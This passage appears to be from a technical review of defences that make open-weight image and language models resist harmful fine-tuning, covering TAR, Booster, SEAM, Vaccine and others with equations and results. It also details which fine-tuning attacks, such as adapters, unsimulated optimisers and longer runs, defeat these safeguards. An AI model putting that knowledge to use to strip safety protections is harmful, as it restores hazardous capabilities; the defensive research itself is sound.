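AdvUnlearn looked almost as good as ResAlign at release but was nearly back to the original model's behaviour after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, so the test at release poorly predicted behaviour after fine-tuning. ResAlign's lead was smaller on a second measure, which used another classifier and 200 other prompts. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, that classifier flagged 5.5% of images from ResAlign and 8.2% from ESD. DiffusionDB also supplied some of the prompts for ResAlign's simulated fine-tuning runs. The researchers checked that the two sets shared no items, but the test data still resembled the training data.

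The protection lasted through fine-tuning with four popular methods for teaching an image model a new subject or style, including two that the simulation had not covered. In each case, the detector flagged at most 0.5% of images, and the model learned the new subject about as well as the original model did. When the fine-tuning data contained explicit images, all the protection methods became less effective, ResAlign less so than the others. In attacks designed specifically against ResAlign, fine-tuning on explicit images alone brought the share of flagged images back to about 24%. Li and colleagues consider perfect resistance to such data inherently difficult, if not impossible. The evidence therefore supports ResAlign as protection against accidents much more than against hostile fine-tuning.

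### Where ResAlign's improvement comes from

Li and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and measured the flagged rate after DreamBench++. Without any of them, the rate was 22.7%. Adding the implicit gradient reduced it to 18.3%, then varying the simulated data reduced it to 3.2%, and varying the other settings reduced it to 1.9%. Most of the improvement came when they varied the data, so the set of simulated fine-tuners, 𝒜, seems to have mattered more than how they computed the gradient. However, adding the parts in a different order might have changed how much each one appeared to contribute.

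The same pattern appeared across types of fine-tuning. A version that had simulated only full fine-tuning let through 2.8% after full fine-tuning but 8.4% after LoRA. A version that had simulated only LoRA let through 9.6% after full fine-tuning and 4.5% after LoRA. Simulating both gave 3.0% and 5.1% respectively, slightly worse than simulating only the type used later.

The choice of gradient still mattered in the complete method. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, the flagged rate was 16% with a first-order gradient and 7% with an implicit gradient. Training on a single A100 GPU took 50 minutes with the first-order gradient and 58 minutes with the implicit one, with a peak memory of about 56 GB. Exact differentiation could handle at most 3 inner steps on the same hardware.

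Greater accuracy may not be why the implicit gradient performed better. In gently curved directions, K plain gradient steps of size η act like an envelope with γ = ηK. Even the largest step size and the longest run in the simulation give a γ of only 0.003, not 1. For such runs, the first-order gradient should usually be more accurate than the implicit one. The comparison is less simple for runs that used Adam, because Adam rescales its steps.

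Another concern is that, with γ = 1, the cut-off series converges only if every curvature is below 1 in size. In a direction with a curvature of 10, the correct factor is 0.09, but five iterations give 9,091. Li and colleagues report that the iteration converged quickly. They also report that larger values of γ made the results less stable, which is consistent with this condition. They clip large gradients during training, which could hide a failure to converge. Anyone reproducing the method should check how well x₅ solves the linear system, or use conjugate gradients instead if the matrix is positive definite.

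Li and colleagues offer a different explanation for ResAlign's success, which they present as qualitative. If fine-tuning moved the weights in random directions, minimising the expected rise in L_out would be the same as minimising the sum of L_out's curvatures, so ResAlign would favour flat regions where small changes do little harm. But Springer and colleagues argue that curvature steers fine-tuning towards sensitive directions, in which case assuming random directions would understate the damage.

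As a side effect, models trained with ResAlign often produce distorted or mosaic-like pictures for explicit prompts, and sometimes for harmless prompts that resemble them. Replacing ResAlign's outer loss with one from ESD, which trains the model to produce normal but safe pictures, raised the flagged rate to 6.1% at release and 11.8% after LoRA fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. ResAlign's standard quality scores on ordinary prompts stayed close to the original model's. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) tested a version of ResAlign, tuned to preserve usefulness, on harder prompts that require the model to combine objects, attributes and positions correctly. Eight of the nine scores fell, by up to 11.4%, and one rose by 11.0%.

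### Choosing a gradient

A developer can compare the approximations against the exact gradient on a small model and a short run, where the exact gradient is feasible to compute. The angle between an approximation and the exact gradient is more informative than their difference in size, although size also matters when there is a retain loss. The table assumes an inner loop of K steps.

| Gradient | Memory | Compute beyond the inner loop | Assumptions | Typical failure |
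|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | K states, or far fewer with REPLAY | K Hessian-vector products, plus reruns of the inner loop if states are missing | Every step is differentiable and reproducible | The gradient vanishes or explodes over long runs, or the states don't fit in memory |
| First-order | The current state and a copy of the starting weights, for any K | One ordinary gradient | The inner loop adds nearly the same vector wherever it starts | It overvalues changes that fine-tuning will erase, and can point the wrong way if steps overshoot |
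| Implicit | The final weights and a few vectors of the same size, for any K | One ordinary gradient and several Hessian-vector products (five in iMAML's and ResAlign's experiments) | The inner loop nearly minimises the penalised loss, and λI + H is positive definite | It gives a precise answer for a point that real fine-tuning doesn't reach, or the linear solver fails to converge |

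## Training against simulated hostile fine-tuning

ResAlign prepares a model mainly for users who mean no harm. To prepare for a hostile fine-tuner, a developer has to simulate training aimed solely at defeating the outer loss. Researchers first tried this on a tiny text model in 2022, then on image models, and in 2024 on a language model with 8 billion weights.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson and colleagues compared the hostile fine-tuner's result with what they could achieve without the released model. If fine-tuning the model works no better than training a network with random weights, the release has given them nothing. For a fine-tuner with n examples D_n, the benefit of having the model is

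$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F} M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal F} M\big(f(\theta_{\text{random}},D_n)\big),$$

where M is performance on the harmful task and 𝓕 is the set of fine-tuning procedures available. The developer wants this to be zero or less. Each maximum selects the fine-tuner's best run.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulates K steps of fine-tuning on the harmful task and then changes the starting weights to lower

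$$L_{\text{desired}}(\theta)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_{\text{harm}}(\phi_k).$$

The first term acts as the retain loss and covers one wanted task. MLAC also trains the simulated fine-tuner, by learning the step size and initial output layer that make the harmful fine-tuning work best. This leaves a loophole in yes-or-no tasks, because a model that reverses every answer has a high loss but still contains the information needed to answer correctly. Henderson and colleagues closed the loophole by applying the best linear correction to the simulated fine-tuner's outputs before scoring them.

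They tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The model had to still identify a person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. They replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a random network could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples. For each test, they used the evaluation data to pick the best of 50 fine-tuning runs, and this selection favoured the fine-tuner.

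The protected model learned to classify gender about as poorly as a random network, however many examples it received, and it still classified professions well. An older method that removes the information without simulating any fine-tuning had no visible effect once fine-tuning began. Simulating 16 steps kept gender classification near the random network's level, even when the test runs lasted up to 1,000 steps. But the model was tiny, and the test runs used the same task as the simulation. Henderson and colleagues left tests on larger models and on related but different data sets to later work.

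### SOPHON

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to image classifiers and diffusion models. It alternates ordinary training on the original task with updates that simulate 50 steps of fine-tuning on a restricted kind of image. Each of these updates adds up the losses from every simulated step and changes the starting weights using a first-order gradient. The simulated runs vary in step size and in the number of examples per step, and some replace the model's last layer with a random one.

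Deng and colleagues found that they couldn't simply maximise the classifier's cross-entropy, the standard loss −log ŷ, where ŷ is the probability of the right answer. The slope of this loss with respect to the score z_i that the network gives class i is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=\hat y_i-y_i,$$

where y_i is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. In ordinary training the slope shrinks as the model improves. For a developer who is making the model worse, it grows towards its largest value and stays there, so the updates never settle. In their experiments this produced sudden jumps and invalid numbers.

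They replaced it with losses whose slope vanishes when the developer succeeds. One minimises −log(1 − ŷ), so its slope goes to zero as the right answer becomes improbable. It needs labels and blocks only the labelled task. Another pulls the outputs towards a uniform distribution, and its slope reaches zero when every class is equally likely. It needs only the images and blocks every classification task on them. For diffusion models, they trained the network to predict zero noise on restricted images. They used the two classification losses more than 200 times without instability.

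In the main test, they protected a classifier against learning CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After 20 passes through the data, the unprotected model reached 84.8% accuracy, a network trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the protected model reached 15.2%. Guessing gives 10%. The protected model's accuracy on its original task fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. They also protected a diffusion model against learning to generate faces, with similar results. After fine-tuning, its error was higher than that of a model trained from scratch.

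The 15.2% came from fine-tuning with one optimiser. With three of the other four optimisers that Deng and colleagues tried, accuracy was still rising when the test ended, so they trained for 30 more passes. Two of these runs then reached 75.6% and 78.8%, better than training from scratch, although Deng and colleagues estimate that the runs took about ten times as much effort. The third averaged 49.8% with very large variation. One of the three used the same optimiser as the simulation, so an unfamiliar optimiser can't be the only reason the protection failed. The simulated runs were also much shorter than the tests.

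### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues extended the approach to language models with tampering attack resistance (TAR). Training minimises the general objective with weight λ_TR on the outer loss, here called the tamper-resistance loss L_TR, and weight λ_retain on the retain loss. Only the ratio of the weights affects where the optimum lies, so the values used for biosecurity, λ_TR = 4 and λ_retain = 1, are equivalent to λ = 0.25 in the earlier notation.

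1. Install an ordinary safeguard. For knowledge, TAR assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model's internal activations on hazardous text to line up with those vectors, while ordinary training on harmless text continues. For refusals, it starts from a model that already refuses.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, using a randomly chosen simulated fine-tuner.
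3. Compute L_TR at several points along this run, on a batch of hazardous text that the simulated fine-tuner doesn't train on.
4. Take the first-order gradient of L_TR at each point, and average these gradients to get g_TR.
5. Compute g_retain, the gradient of the retain loss at the starting weights, on harmless text.
6. Move the starting weights a small step against λ_TR g_TR + λ_retain g_retain, discard the copy, and return to step 2.

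For knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated steps 2 to 6 for 750 outer updates. Scoring every fourth step of a 64-step run would give them results for 16 run lengths, which would take 544 steps to get from separate runs. These results aren't independent, because they come from the same run. At one such run per update, the 750 updates still take 48,000 simulated steps. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model in all their main experiments, on eight A100 graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each.

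The retain loss is

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2\Big].$$

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss on harmless text x, h is the model's hidden activations, and h_ref is those of a reference model. Tamirisa and colleagues included the second term because they found it kept general ability high. This is probably because the first term depends only on the predicted probability of the next token. A model can keep those predictions nearly right on the retain data while losing abilities that are rarely needed to predict that data. The activations contain thousands of numbers per token, so matching them constrains the model much more tightly.

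The paper's formula compares the activations with those of the model after step 1, but its algorithm listing uses the model before step 1, so anyone implementing this has to choose between them. The two models' activations should be similar on harmless text if the initial safeguard was precise.

### Why the outer loss matters so much

Tamirisa and colleagues first followed MLAC in maximising the fine-tuner's cross-entropy. The model learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps of the simulated run, but it soon came down and stayed low. When they maximised the entropy of the model's predictions instead, the whole simulated run was eventually affected. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

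$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where p_i is the probability of token i. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.76.

The first-order gradient suggests a reason for the difference. If the simulated fine-tuner takes plain gradient steps of size η, the run moves the weights by

$$\phi_K-\theta=-\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\nabla L_{\text{in}}(\phi_k).$$

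A developer who maximises L_in along the simulated fine-tuning run sums nearly the same gradients as the fine-tuner and moves the starting parameters in the direction +Σ∇L_in(φ_k). Apart from differences in the sampled data, this is the fine-tuner's path in reverse. It amounts to reversing the Reptile update, so that the starting parameters move away from the result of fine-tuning instead of towards it.

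In the one-weight example with steps of size 0.1, moving the start from 0 to −1 raises the fine-tuner's loss by 3 at the beginning of the run but by only 0.035 after ten steps, because the slope is steeper further from the minimum.

Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so a developer can improve the average indefinitely through the first few steps alone. The missing limit can't be the whole explanation, because Tamirisa and colleagues still saw the problem when they capped the cross-entropy at 11.76 in their comparison, so the gradient's direction probably matters as well as its size.

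Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right, so its gradient isn't simply the reverse of the fine-tuner's. High entropy is also a stricter requirement than high cross-entropy, because a confidently wrong model has high cross-entropy but low entropy, and fine-tuning can correct its answers quickly. If the entropy is still 11 after the simulated run, no token can have a probability above about 9%, so the fine-tuner can't have taught the model to predict anything with confidence. To satisfy this loss at step 64, the developer has to find weights from which 64 steps of training fail to produce confident predictions. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as flattening the fine-tuner's loss at a high value instead of raising only its starting point.

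SOPHON's uniform-distribution loss has the same optimum, and Deng and colleagues chose it because it made training stable. TAR's results suggest that this loss has a second advantage when the developer also wants the effect to last through the run.

Maximum entropy is an unsuitable objective for refusals, because a model that refuses has to produce a coherent sentence. Tamirisa and colleagues instead used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss computed on pairs of answers, as the outer loss. The simulated fine-tuner trains the model on compliant answers, and the DPO loss is then computed on the resulting model. It falls as that model assigns more probability to the refusal relative to the compliant answer, compared with a fixed reference model.

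### TAR's results on hazardous knowledge

The table compares TAR with the unmodified model and with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. General accuracy is measured on MMLU, excluding subjects related to the hazardous one. The last column is an average over 26 test runs for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other hazardous subjects. Most runs were 500 steps long.

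| Subject | Model | General accuracy at release | WMDP at release | WMDP after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Unmodified | 67.3% | 70.5% | – |
| Biosecurity | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biosecurity | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | Unmodified | 68.2% | 47.8% | – |
| Chemical security | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemical security | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
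| Cybersecurity | Unmodified | 68.2% | 46.4% | – |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Models trained with RMU and TAR scored similarly on WMDP at release, but fine-tuning removed nearly all of RMU's effect. TAR reduced general accuracy far more, by between 7.5 and 12.6 points.

The biosecurity average of 35.2% combines very different results, which Tamirisa and colleagues list run by run in the published version of the paper. In 18 of the 26 runs, accuracy stayed at 30% or below, close to chance. Two runs reached 43% and 44%, and six reached between 52% and 68%, the highest almost matching the unmodified model's accuracy. A hostile fine-tuner would keep the run that reached 68%. For the other two subjects, the highest results were 38% and 36%, about halfway between chance and the unmodified model's accuracy.

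All eight of the more successful biosecurity runs used a fine-tuning setup that the simulation had left out, although TAR resisted several other setups that were also left out. The paper reports that TAR's robustness varies against adapters such as LoRA and against some step sizes outside the simulated range, and that the method is sensitive to the choice of simulated fine-tuners.

Some of the test runs also influenced the design. Tamirisa and colleagues added them after finding that they broke earlier versions of TAR, and then changed the simulation to resist them. This is a sensible way to build a safeguard, but the average probably overstates how well the method works as a result. An independent re-evaluation also prompted them to correct two problems in the first release. Some hazardous text had got into the retain data, and a software fault had made the test runs repeat data orders from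 training. After the corrections, protection was consistent for 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps it varied with the order of the data.

One biosecurity test run helps to explain the successes. The model's entropy stayed near the maximum for about 200 steps, and the fine-tuner's loss never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps. A loss of 7 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 0.1%, so the fine-tuned model had learned very little about the text. With LLMU, another unlearning method, the loss took fewer than 20 steps to drop to the level at which knowledge returns.

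Tamirisa and colleagues report that general accuracy was also low in the fine-tuned models where the safeguard held. WMDP accuracy near chance may therefore mean that fine-tuning broke the model, not that a working model would lack the hazardous knowledge. A hostile fine-tuner gains nothing from a broken model, but Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate user whose data happened to contain some hazardous text could break the model in the same way.

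Fine-tuning on clearly unrelated data worked normally. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

### TAR's results on refusals

The protection for refusals was much weaker. After five test runs on harmful conversations, attempts to get forbidden answers from the TAR model succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. The paper's table gives these figures, but its text gives 61.7% for TAR.

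TAR also made the model worse at release. Before any fine-tuning, attempts succeeded 31.4% of the time against TAR and 14.7% against the ordinary model. The score for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A developer using TAR would accept about twice as many failures for everyone who uses the released model in exchange for a modest reduction after hostile fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues say they didn't prioritise behaviour before fine-tuning, and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard.

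The difference from the knowledge results fits the earlier finding that it is easier to reverse a disposition than to restore missing knowledge. It isn't a clean comparison, because the refusal version used a different outer loss, gave it a much smaller weight, and ran for only 100 outer updates.

Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted the two forerunners to Llama. Their version of MLAC had 49.1% general accuracy and scored 50.6% on the biosecurity questions after fine-tuning, both worse than TAR. Their version of SOPHON scored 28.3% on the same questions after fine-tuning, but its general accuracy was only 27.2%, barely above guessing. These results show that the older methods don't transfer easily, but the developers of a competing method made the adaptations, so someone else might still be able to make them work.

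### AntiDote: a network in place of the fine-tuning run

Most of TAR's computation goes into the simulated runs. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, train a second network to produce the weight changes directly. This kind of network, whose output is weights for another network, goes by the name of hypernetwork. It receives the language model's internal activations on a harmful prompt and produces two small matrices U and V for each layer it attacks. Their product, ΔW = VU, is a LoRA-style change to that layer's weights. (The paper prints the product as VᵀU, which doesn't fit the dimensions it gives.)

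The two networks take turns. With the language model frozen, the hypernetwork learns to make the altered model prefer a harmful answer y_h to a safe one y_s. With the hypernetwork frozen, the language model trains a LoRA adapter of its own to lower

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_{\text{altered}}(y_s\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{altered}}(y_h\mid x)\big),$$

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A separate retain loss uses the model without the hypernetwork's changes. It combines the usual loss on general tasks with a KL divergence from the original model. Sanyal and colleagues credit this separation for AntiDote's good general performance, but TAR's retain loss also uses the unaltered model.

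Because the hypernetwork is differentiable, the gradient can pass through it without the first-order approximation. This removes one source of error but adds another, since the weight change now comes from the hypernetwork rather than from a training run. The hypernetwork tailors each change to a prompt, which may make it stronger than real fine-tuning in some respects, but the change is always low-rank and doesn't build up over hundreds of steps.

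Sanyal and colleagues ran all their experiments on three A6000 graphics cards. For a model with 12 billion weights, AntiDote ran nearly as fast as Booster, a method that simulates a single harmful step, and used 73.6 GB of memory compared with Booster's 82.5 GB.

The AntiDote paper tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights by fine-tuning each on a mixture of 20% harmful and 80% harmless data. On the largest, Gemma 3 27B, 9.8% of answers to harmful prompts were unsafe with AntiDote, against 44.2% with ordinary safety training, 33.0% with TAR and 13.5% with Booster. Averaged over all ten models, the rates were 7.4% for AntiDote, 38.6% for ordinary safety training, 29.0% for TAR and 9.6% for Booster. Accuracy on the harmless task stayed about the same.

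AntiDote's advantage over Booster is therefore small and inconsistent. Booster did slightly better on one of the ten models. In a second experiment on four general benchmarks, Booster and Vaccine, which trains a model to tolerate disturbances of its activations, both did better than AntiDote on one of them. The paper's text still describes AntiDote's rate as consistently the lowest. The test was also fairly mild, since even models with ordinary safety training gave safe answers more than half the time afterwards. Sanyal and colleagues also report good results against 52 other attacks, but these include altered prompts as well as altered weights, so they are weaker evidence about fine-tuning.

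### Which runs to simulate

TAR's effectiveness depends heavily on which fine-tuning runs it simulates. Its early versions failed when the fine-tuner combined harmless and hazardous training. Adding runs of that kind to the simulation lowered the average WMDP score after those attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 test runs from 44.9% to 35.2%. ResAlign gained more from varied simulated data than from a better gradient.

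TAR's final biosecurity simulation contained six fine-tuners, which differed in their data and step size. All of them changed every weight; none used adapters, which later proved to be one of TAR's weak points. A developer should include adapters from the beginning, along with several optimisers and data sets. After that, the most useful additions are attacks that break the current version. The developer should also reserve some kinds of fine-tuning for the final test, which would otherwise show only that the safeguard resists attacks it was trained against.

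Simulating hostile fine-tuning also requires harmful data. Henderson and colleagues point out that the developer has to name the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it, and that the collection can itself be dangerous. TAR's chemistry experiments used a private data set. A developer who can't obtain realistic data will train the model against a weaker fine-tuner than the real one.

### How long the runs should be

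Tamirisa and colleagues tried simulated runs of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps in TAR, and each increase delayed the point at which a 1,000-step test run began to make progress. They settled on 64 as a compromise between protection and compute.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a cheaper way to use long runs. Its method, PATCHER, simulates many steps of hostile fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then keeps δ fixed for k updates that lower

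$$\alpha L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where L_safe is the loss on safe answers and α sets the balance between behaviour after fine-tuning and at release. The first-order approximation already treats the run as adding a fixed vector, and PATCHER reuses that vector. If a 500-step run serves for 100 updates, each update needs only five simulated steps.

The paper bounds the relative error of the first-order gradient when the developer simulates T_train steps and the real run lasts T_test, which is at least as long:

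$$\text{error}\le \eta\big[M_- T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big]+O(\eta^2).$$

M₋ and M₊ bound the curvature of the fine-tuner's loss and the safety loss respectively, and G bounds the ratio of their gradients. Simulating longer runs shrinks the second term, which vanishes when the lengths match. Reusing δ adds an error proportional to η²k, which matters little when k is small.

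But lengthening the simulation does not remove the first term. The gradient is sure to point in a useful direction only if the error is below 1, and in the one-weight example, with a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, the first term alone reaches 4 for a 20-step run. The bound therefore supports matching the lengths when steps are small and losses are gently curved, but it gives no guarantee for long hostile runs.

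In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, PATCHER's benefit depended heavily on the fine-tuner's data. After full fine-tuning on one harmful data set, attacks using a standard set of prompts succeeded 18.2% of the time with PATCHER and 56.0% with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on another, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all nine combinations of data and test prompts, with attack success rates from 72.1% to 97.0%. TAR's original refusal tests used a much larger model, so this result doesn't refute them, but the modest gain they found can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

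No simulation length guarantees protection, because the hostile fine-tuner chooses how long to train after the model is released. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) kept training 72 models protected by six other defences, and all of them ended up more harmful than at release. Developers should therefore use the longest simulation their compute budget allows, then test with runs many times longer and report the length at which protection begins to fail.

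### How much weight to give retention

The table shows how TAR's parts and weights affected the biosecurity results.

| Version of TAR | General accuracy | WMDP at release | WMDP after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated fine-tuning only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both, outer loss weighted 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| Both, outer loss weighted 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

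The initial safeguard provides most of the protection at release, but nearly all the protection afterwards comes from training against simulated fine-tuning. Without the initial safeguard, the model showed more knowledge before hostile fine-tuning than after it, because the outer loss evaluates only the fine-tuned weights.

Raising the weight from 1 to 4 lowered the WMDP score after fine-tuning by 4.7 points, but it also lowered general accuracy by 7.8 points. Many developers would prefer the version with the lower weight, though each version's worst run matters more to the choice than these averages.

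The weight is easier to choose once the developer has decided how much general ability the release can lose. The developer can then train several versions, discard those that lose more than that, and compare the worst results of the rest. The comparison should include an ordinary smaller model with the same general accuracy. If the smaller model performs just as poorly on the hazardous subject after hostile fine-tuning, the developer could release it instead and skip the simulation.

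## Methods that do not simulate a whole fine-tuning run

A developer who lacks the compute for simulated runs like TAR's can instead optimise something that is quicker to compute and tends to go with good behaviour after fine-tuning, such as how little one step of harmful fine-tuning would achieve, or how little the model's behaviour changes when the released weights are changed slightly. This requires the additional assumption that what holds for one step or a small change in the weights also holds over a run of hundreds of steps.

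### Booster

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, train a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning would help as little as possible. Write f for the loss on refusals and h for the loss on harmful answers. Booster minimises

$$f(\theta)+\lambda\Big[h(\theta)-h\Big(\theta-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla h(\theta)\rVert}\Big)\Big].$$

The bracket is the fine-tuner's gain from one step of length α. Its exact gradient involves the Hessian, so the method uses a first-order approximation,

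$$\nabla f(\theta)+\lambda\big[\nabla h(\theta)-\nabla h(\theta')\big],$$

where θ′ denotes the weights after the step. Each update needs three gradients instead of one. On a 7-billion-weight model, safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54 and used 8.5 GB more memory.

The approximation loses less accuracy here than it does in MAML. For a small step, the gain is about α‖∇h‖, so Booster in effect penalises the steepness of the harmful loss. The difference between the two gradients is, to leading order, the gradient of that penalty. The approximation drops terms of order α², because every simulated step has the same length. Those terms are also divided by ‖∇h‖, however, so the approximation may become less accurate as Booster flattens the harmful loss.

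Penalising steepness can push a model towards harmful answers. In the one-weight example, the harmful loss (φ − 1)² is flattest at φ = 1, which is the fine-tuner's target. The penalty alone would move the model there, and only the refusal loss prevents it. Something similar seems to happen in real models. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Booster's model had a lower loss on harmful answers than an ordinary safety-trained model, though its loss then fell more slowly during fine-tuning. A developer should therefore check refusals at release and not rely on the penalty.

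In the main test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples that mixed film reviews with harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers afterwards.

| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 |

The Booster model learned to classify the reviews about as well as the ordinary one. But its protection weakened as harmful training increased, as expected of a method that prepares for only one step. With 2,500 examples, a tenth of them harmful, its unsafe rate was 50.9%, compared with 75.3% for ordinary training. The benefit also depended on the customer's task. When the harmless examples came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Booster lowered the unsafe rate only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

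Booster also needs careful tuning. Raising λ from its default of 5 to 20 reduced the unsafe rate to 5.2%, but raising it to 100 gave a rate of 77.2%, far worse than with no protection. Fifty harmful examples were enough for the simulated step, while twenty left the rate at 54%. Those examples came from the same collection as the test examples. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists sensitivity to settings and the lack of tests on other kinds of harmful data as general weaknesses of this approach.

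### SEAM

Instead of slowing the hostile fine-tuner down, a developer can try to spoil the result. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, developed a method called SEAM, which makes harmful training damage the model's general abilities. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient on ordinary, benign ones. SEAM minimises

$$-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta)+\beta\cos(g_h,g_b).$$

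The first term of the training objective raises the loss on harmful answers, so that a hostile fine-tuner needs more training steps. In practice, Wang and colleagues apply a logarithm in this term to limit the damage to ordinary abilities. The refusal loss keeps the model usable and safe at release.

The cosine makes the model self-destruct. A harmful step of size η changes the benign loss by about −η g_h·g_b. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, this change is positive, so each harmful step makes the model worse at everything else. The same expansion described a single step of the inner loop, but here the developer wants fine-tuning to destroy the model's general ability.

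The gradient of the cosine again contains Hessians. SEAM estimates it by comparing gradients at nearby points. With c for the cosine and bars for gradients scaled to length 1, the estimate is

$$\frac1\epsilon\left[\frac{g_b(\theta+\epsilon(\bar g_h-c\,\bar g_b))-g_b(\theta)}{\lVert g_b\rVert}+\frac{g_h(\theta+\epsilon(\bar g_b-c\,\bar g_h))-g_h(\theta)}{\lVert g_h\rVert}\right].$$

(The paper's algorithm listing evaluates the harmful gradient at the wrong one of these two points, so anyone implementing SEAM should follow the formula.) The approximation error grows in proportion to ε, but a very small ε causes rounding errors. Wang and colleagues found that 10⁻³ worked, while 10⁻⁶ and values of 10⁻² or more did not. Adding the cosine roughly tripled the training time.

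SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model learned four ordinary tasks about as well as before. Under the strongest hostile fine-tuning, its general score fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some tests. The score did not collapse this way without the cosine term. The protection also held when Wang and colleagues trained with seven categories of harmful content and attacked with seven others.

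A SEAM model can remain usable when a customer's fine-tuning data contain some harmful examples. When a fifth of the data was harmful and the rest harmless, the average harmfulness score assigned by a classifier rose to 76.6% for the ordinary model but only 9.5% for SEAM, whose general score stayed at 50.8%.

SEAM's weakness is that it makes the gradients oppose each other only at the released weights, for one benign data set. The loss does not require them to stay opposed as the weights move. Wang and colleagues tested several attacks designed with SEAM in mind, but left attackers who deliberately preserve the model's abilities to future work. In an independent comparison, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found TAR substantially more resistant than SEAM and suggested that TAR's simulated runs are the reason. Some of the attacks involved no training,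 so the comparison is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

CTRAP, a related method, simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token after that step. Zloczower and colleagues point out that an attack on such a model succeeds only if the attacked model is both harmful and capable, so a falling loss on harmful answers is weak evidence by itself that the attack worked.

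### Vaccine

Booster and SEAM both need examples of harmful answers. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, use only harmful requests paired with safe answers. They noticed that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activations on these requests, and that the shift grows with the harmful share of the data. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the layer's output on an input x moves by ΔW x. Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing under shifts of this kind:

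$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta;\,e+\varepsilon),$$

where e stands for the activations of all layers and ε for a shift of total size at most ρ. Approximating the loss by a straight line gives the worst shift directly:

$$\varepsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_e L_{\text{refuse}}}{\lVert\nabla_e L_{\text{refuse}}\rVert}.$$

Each update uses one pass through the model to find the shift and another to train with it. A step on Llama-2-7B took 0.73 seconds instead of 0.37 and used almost no extra memory. Shifts in random directions gave around 20 points lower accuracy on the customer's task, at similar or higher unsafe rates.

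With 5% harmful data, Vaccine reduced the unsafe rate from 52.6% to 42.8%. With 20%, it reduced it only from 60.0% to 56.6%. Much of the improvement did not depend on harmful data, since Vaccine's unsafe rate was already 6.2 points lower after fine-tuning on film reviews alone. The safety training in this experiment was also poor, as the Vaccine model gave unsafe answers to 43.8% of requests before any customer fine-tuning. In the later Booster experiments, which started from better safety training, the unsafe rate with 10% harmful data was 28.3% for Vaccine, 33.7% for ordinary training and 8.3% for Booster.

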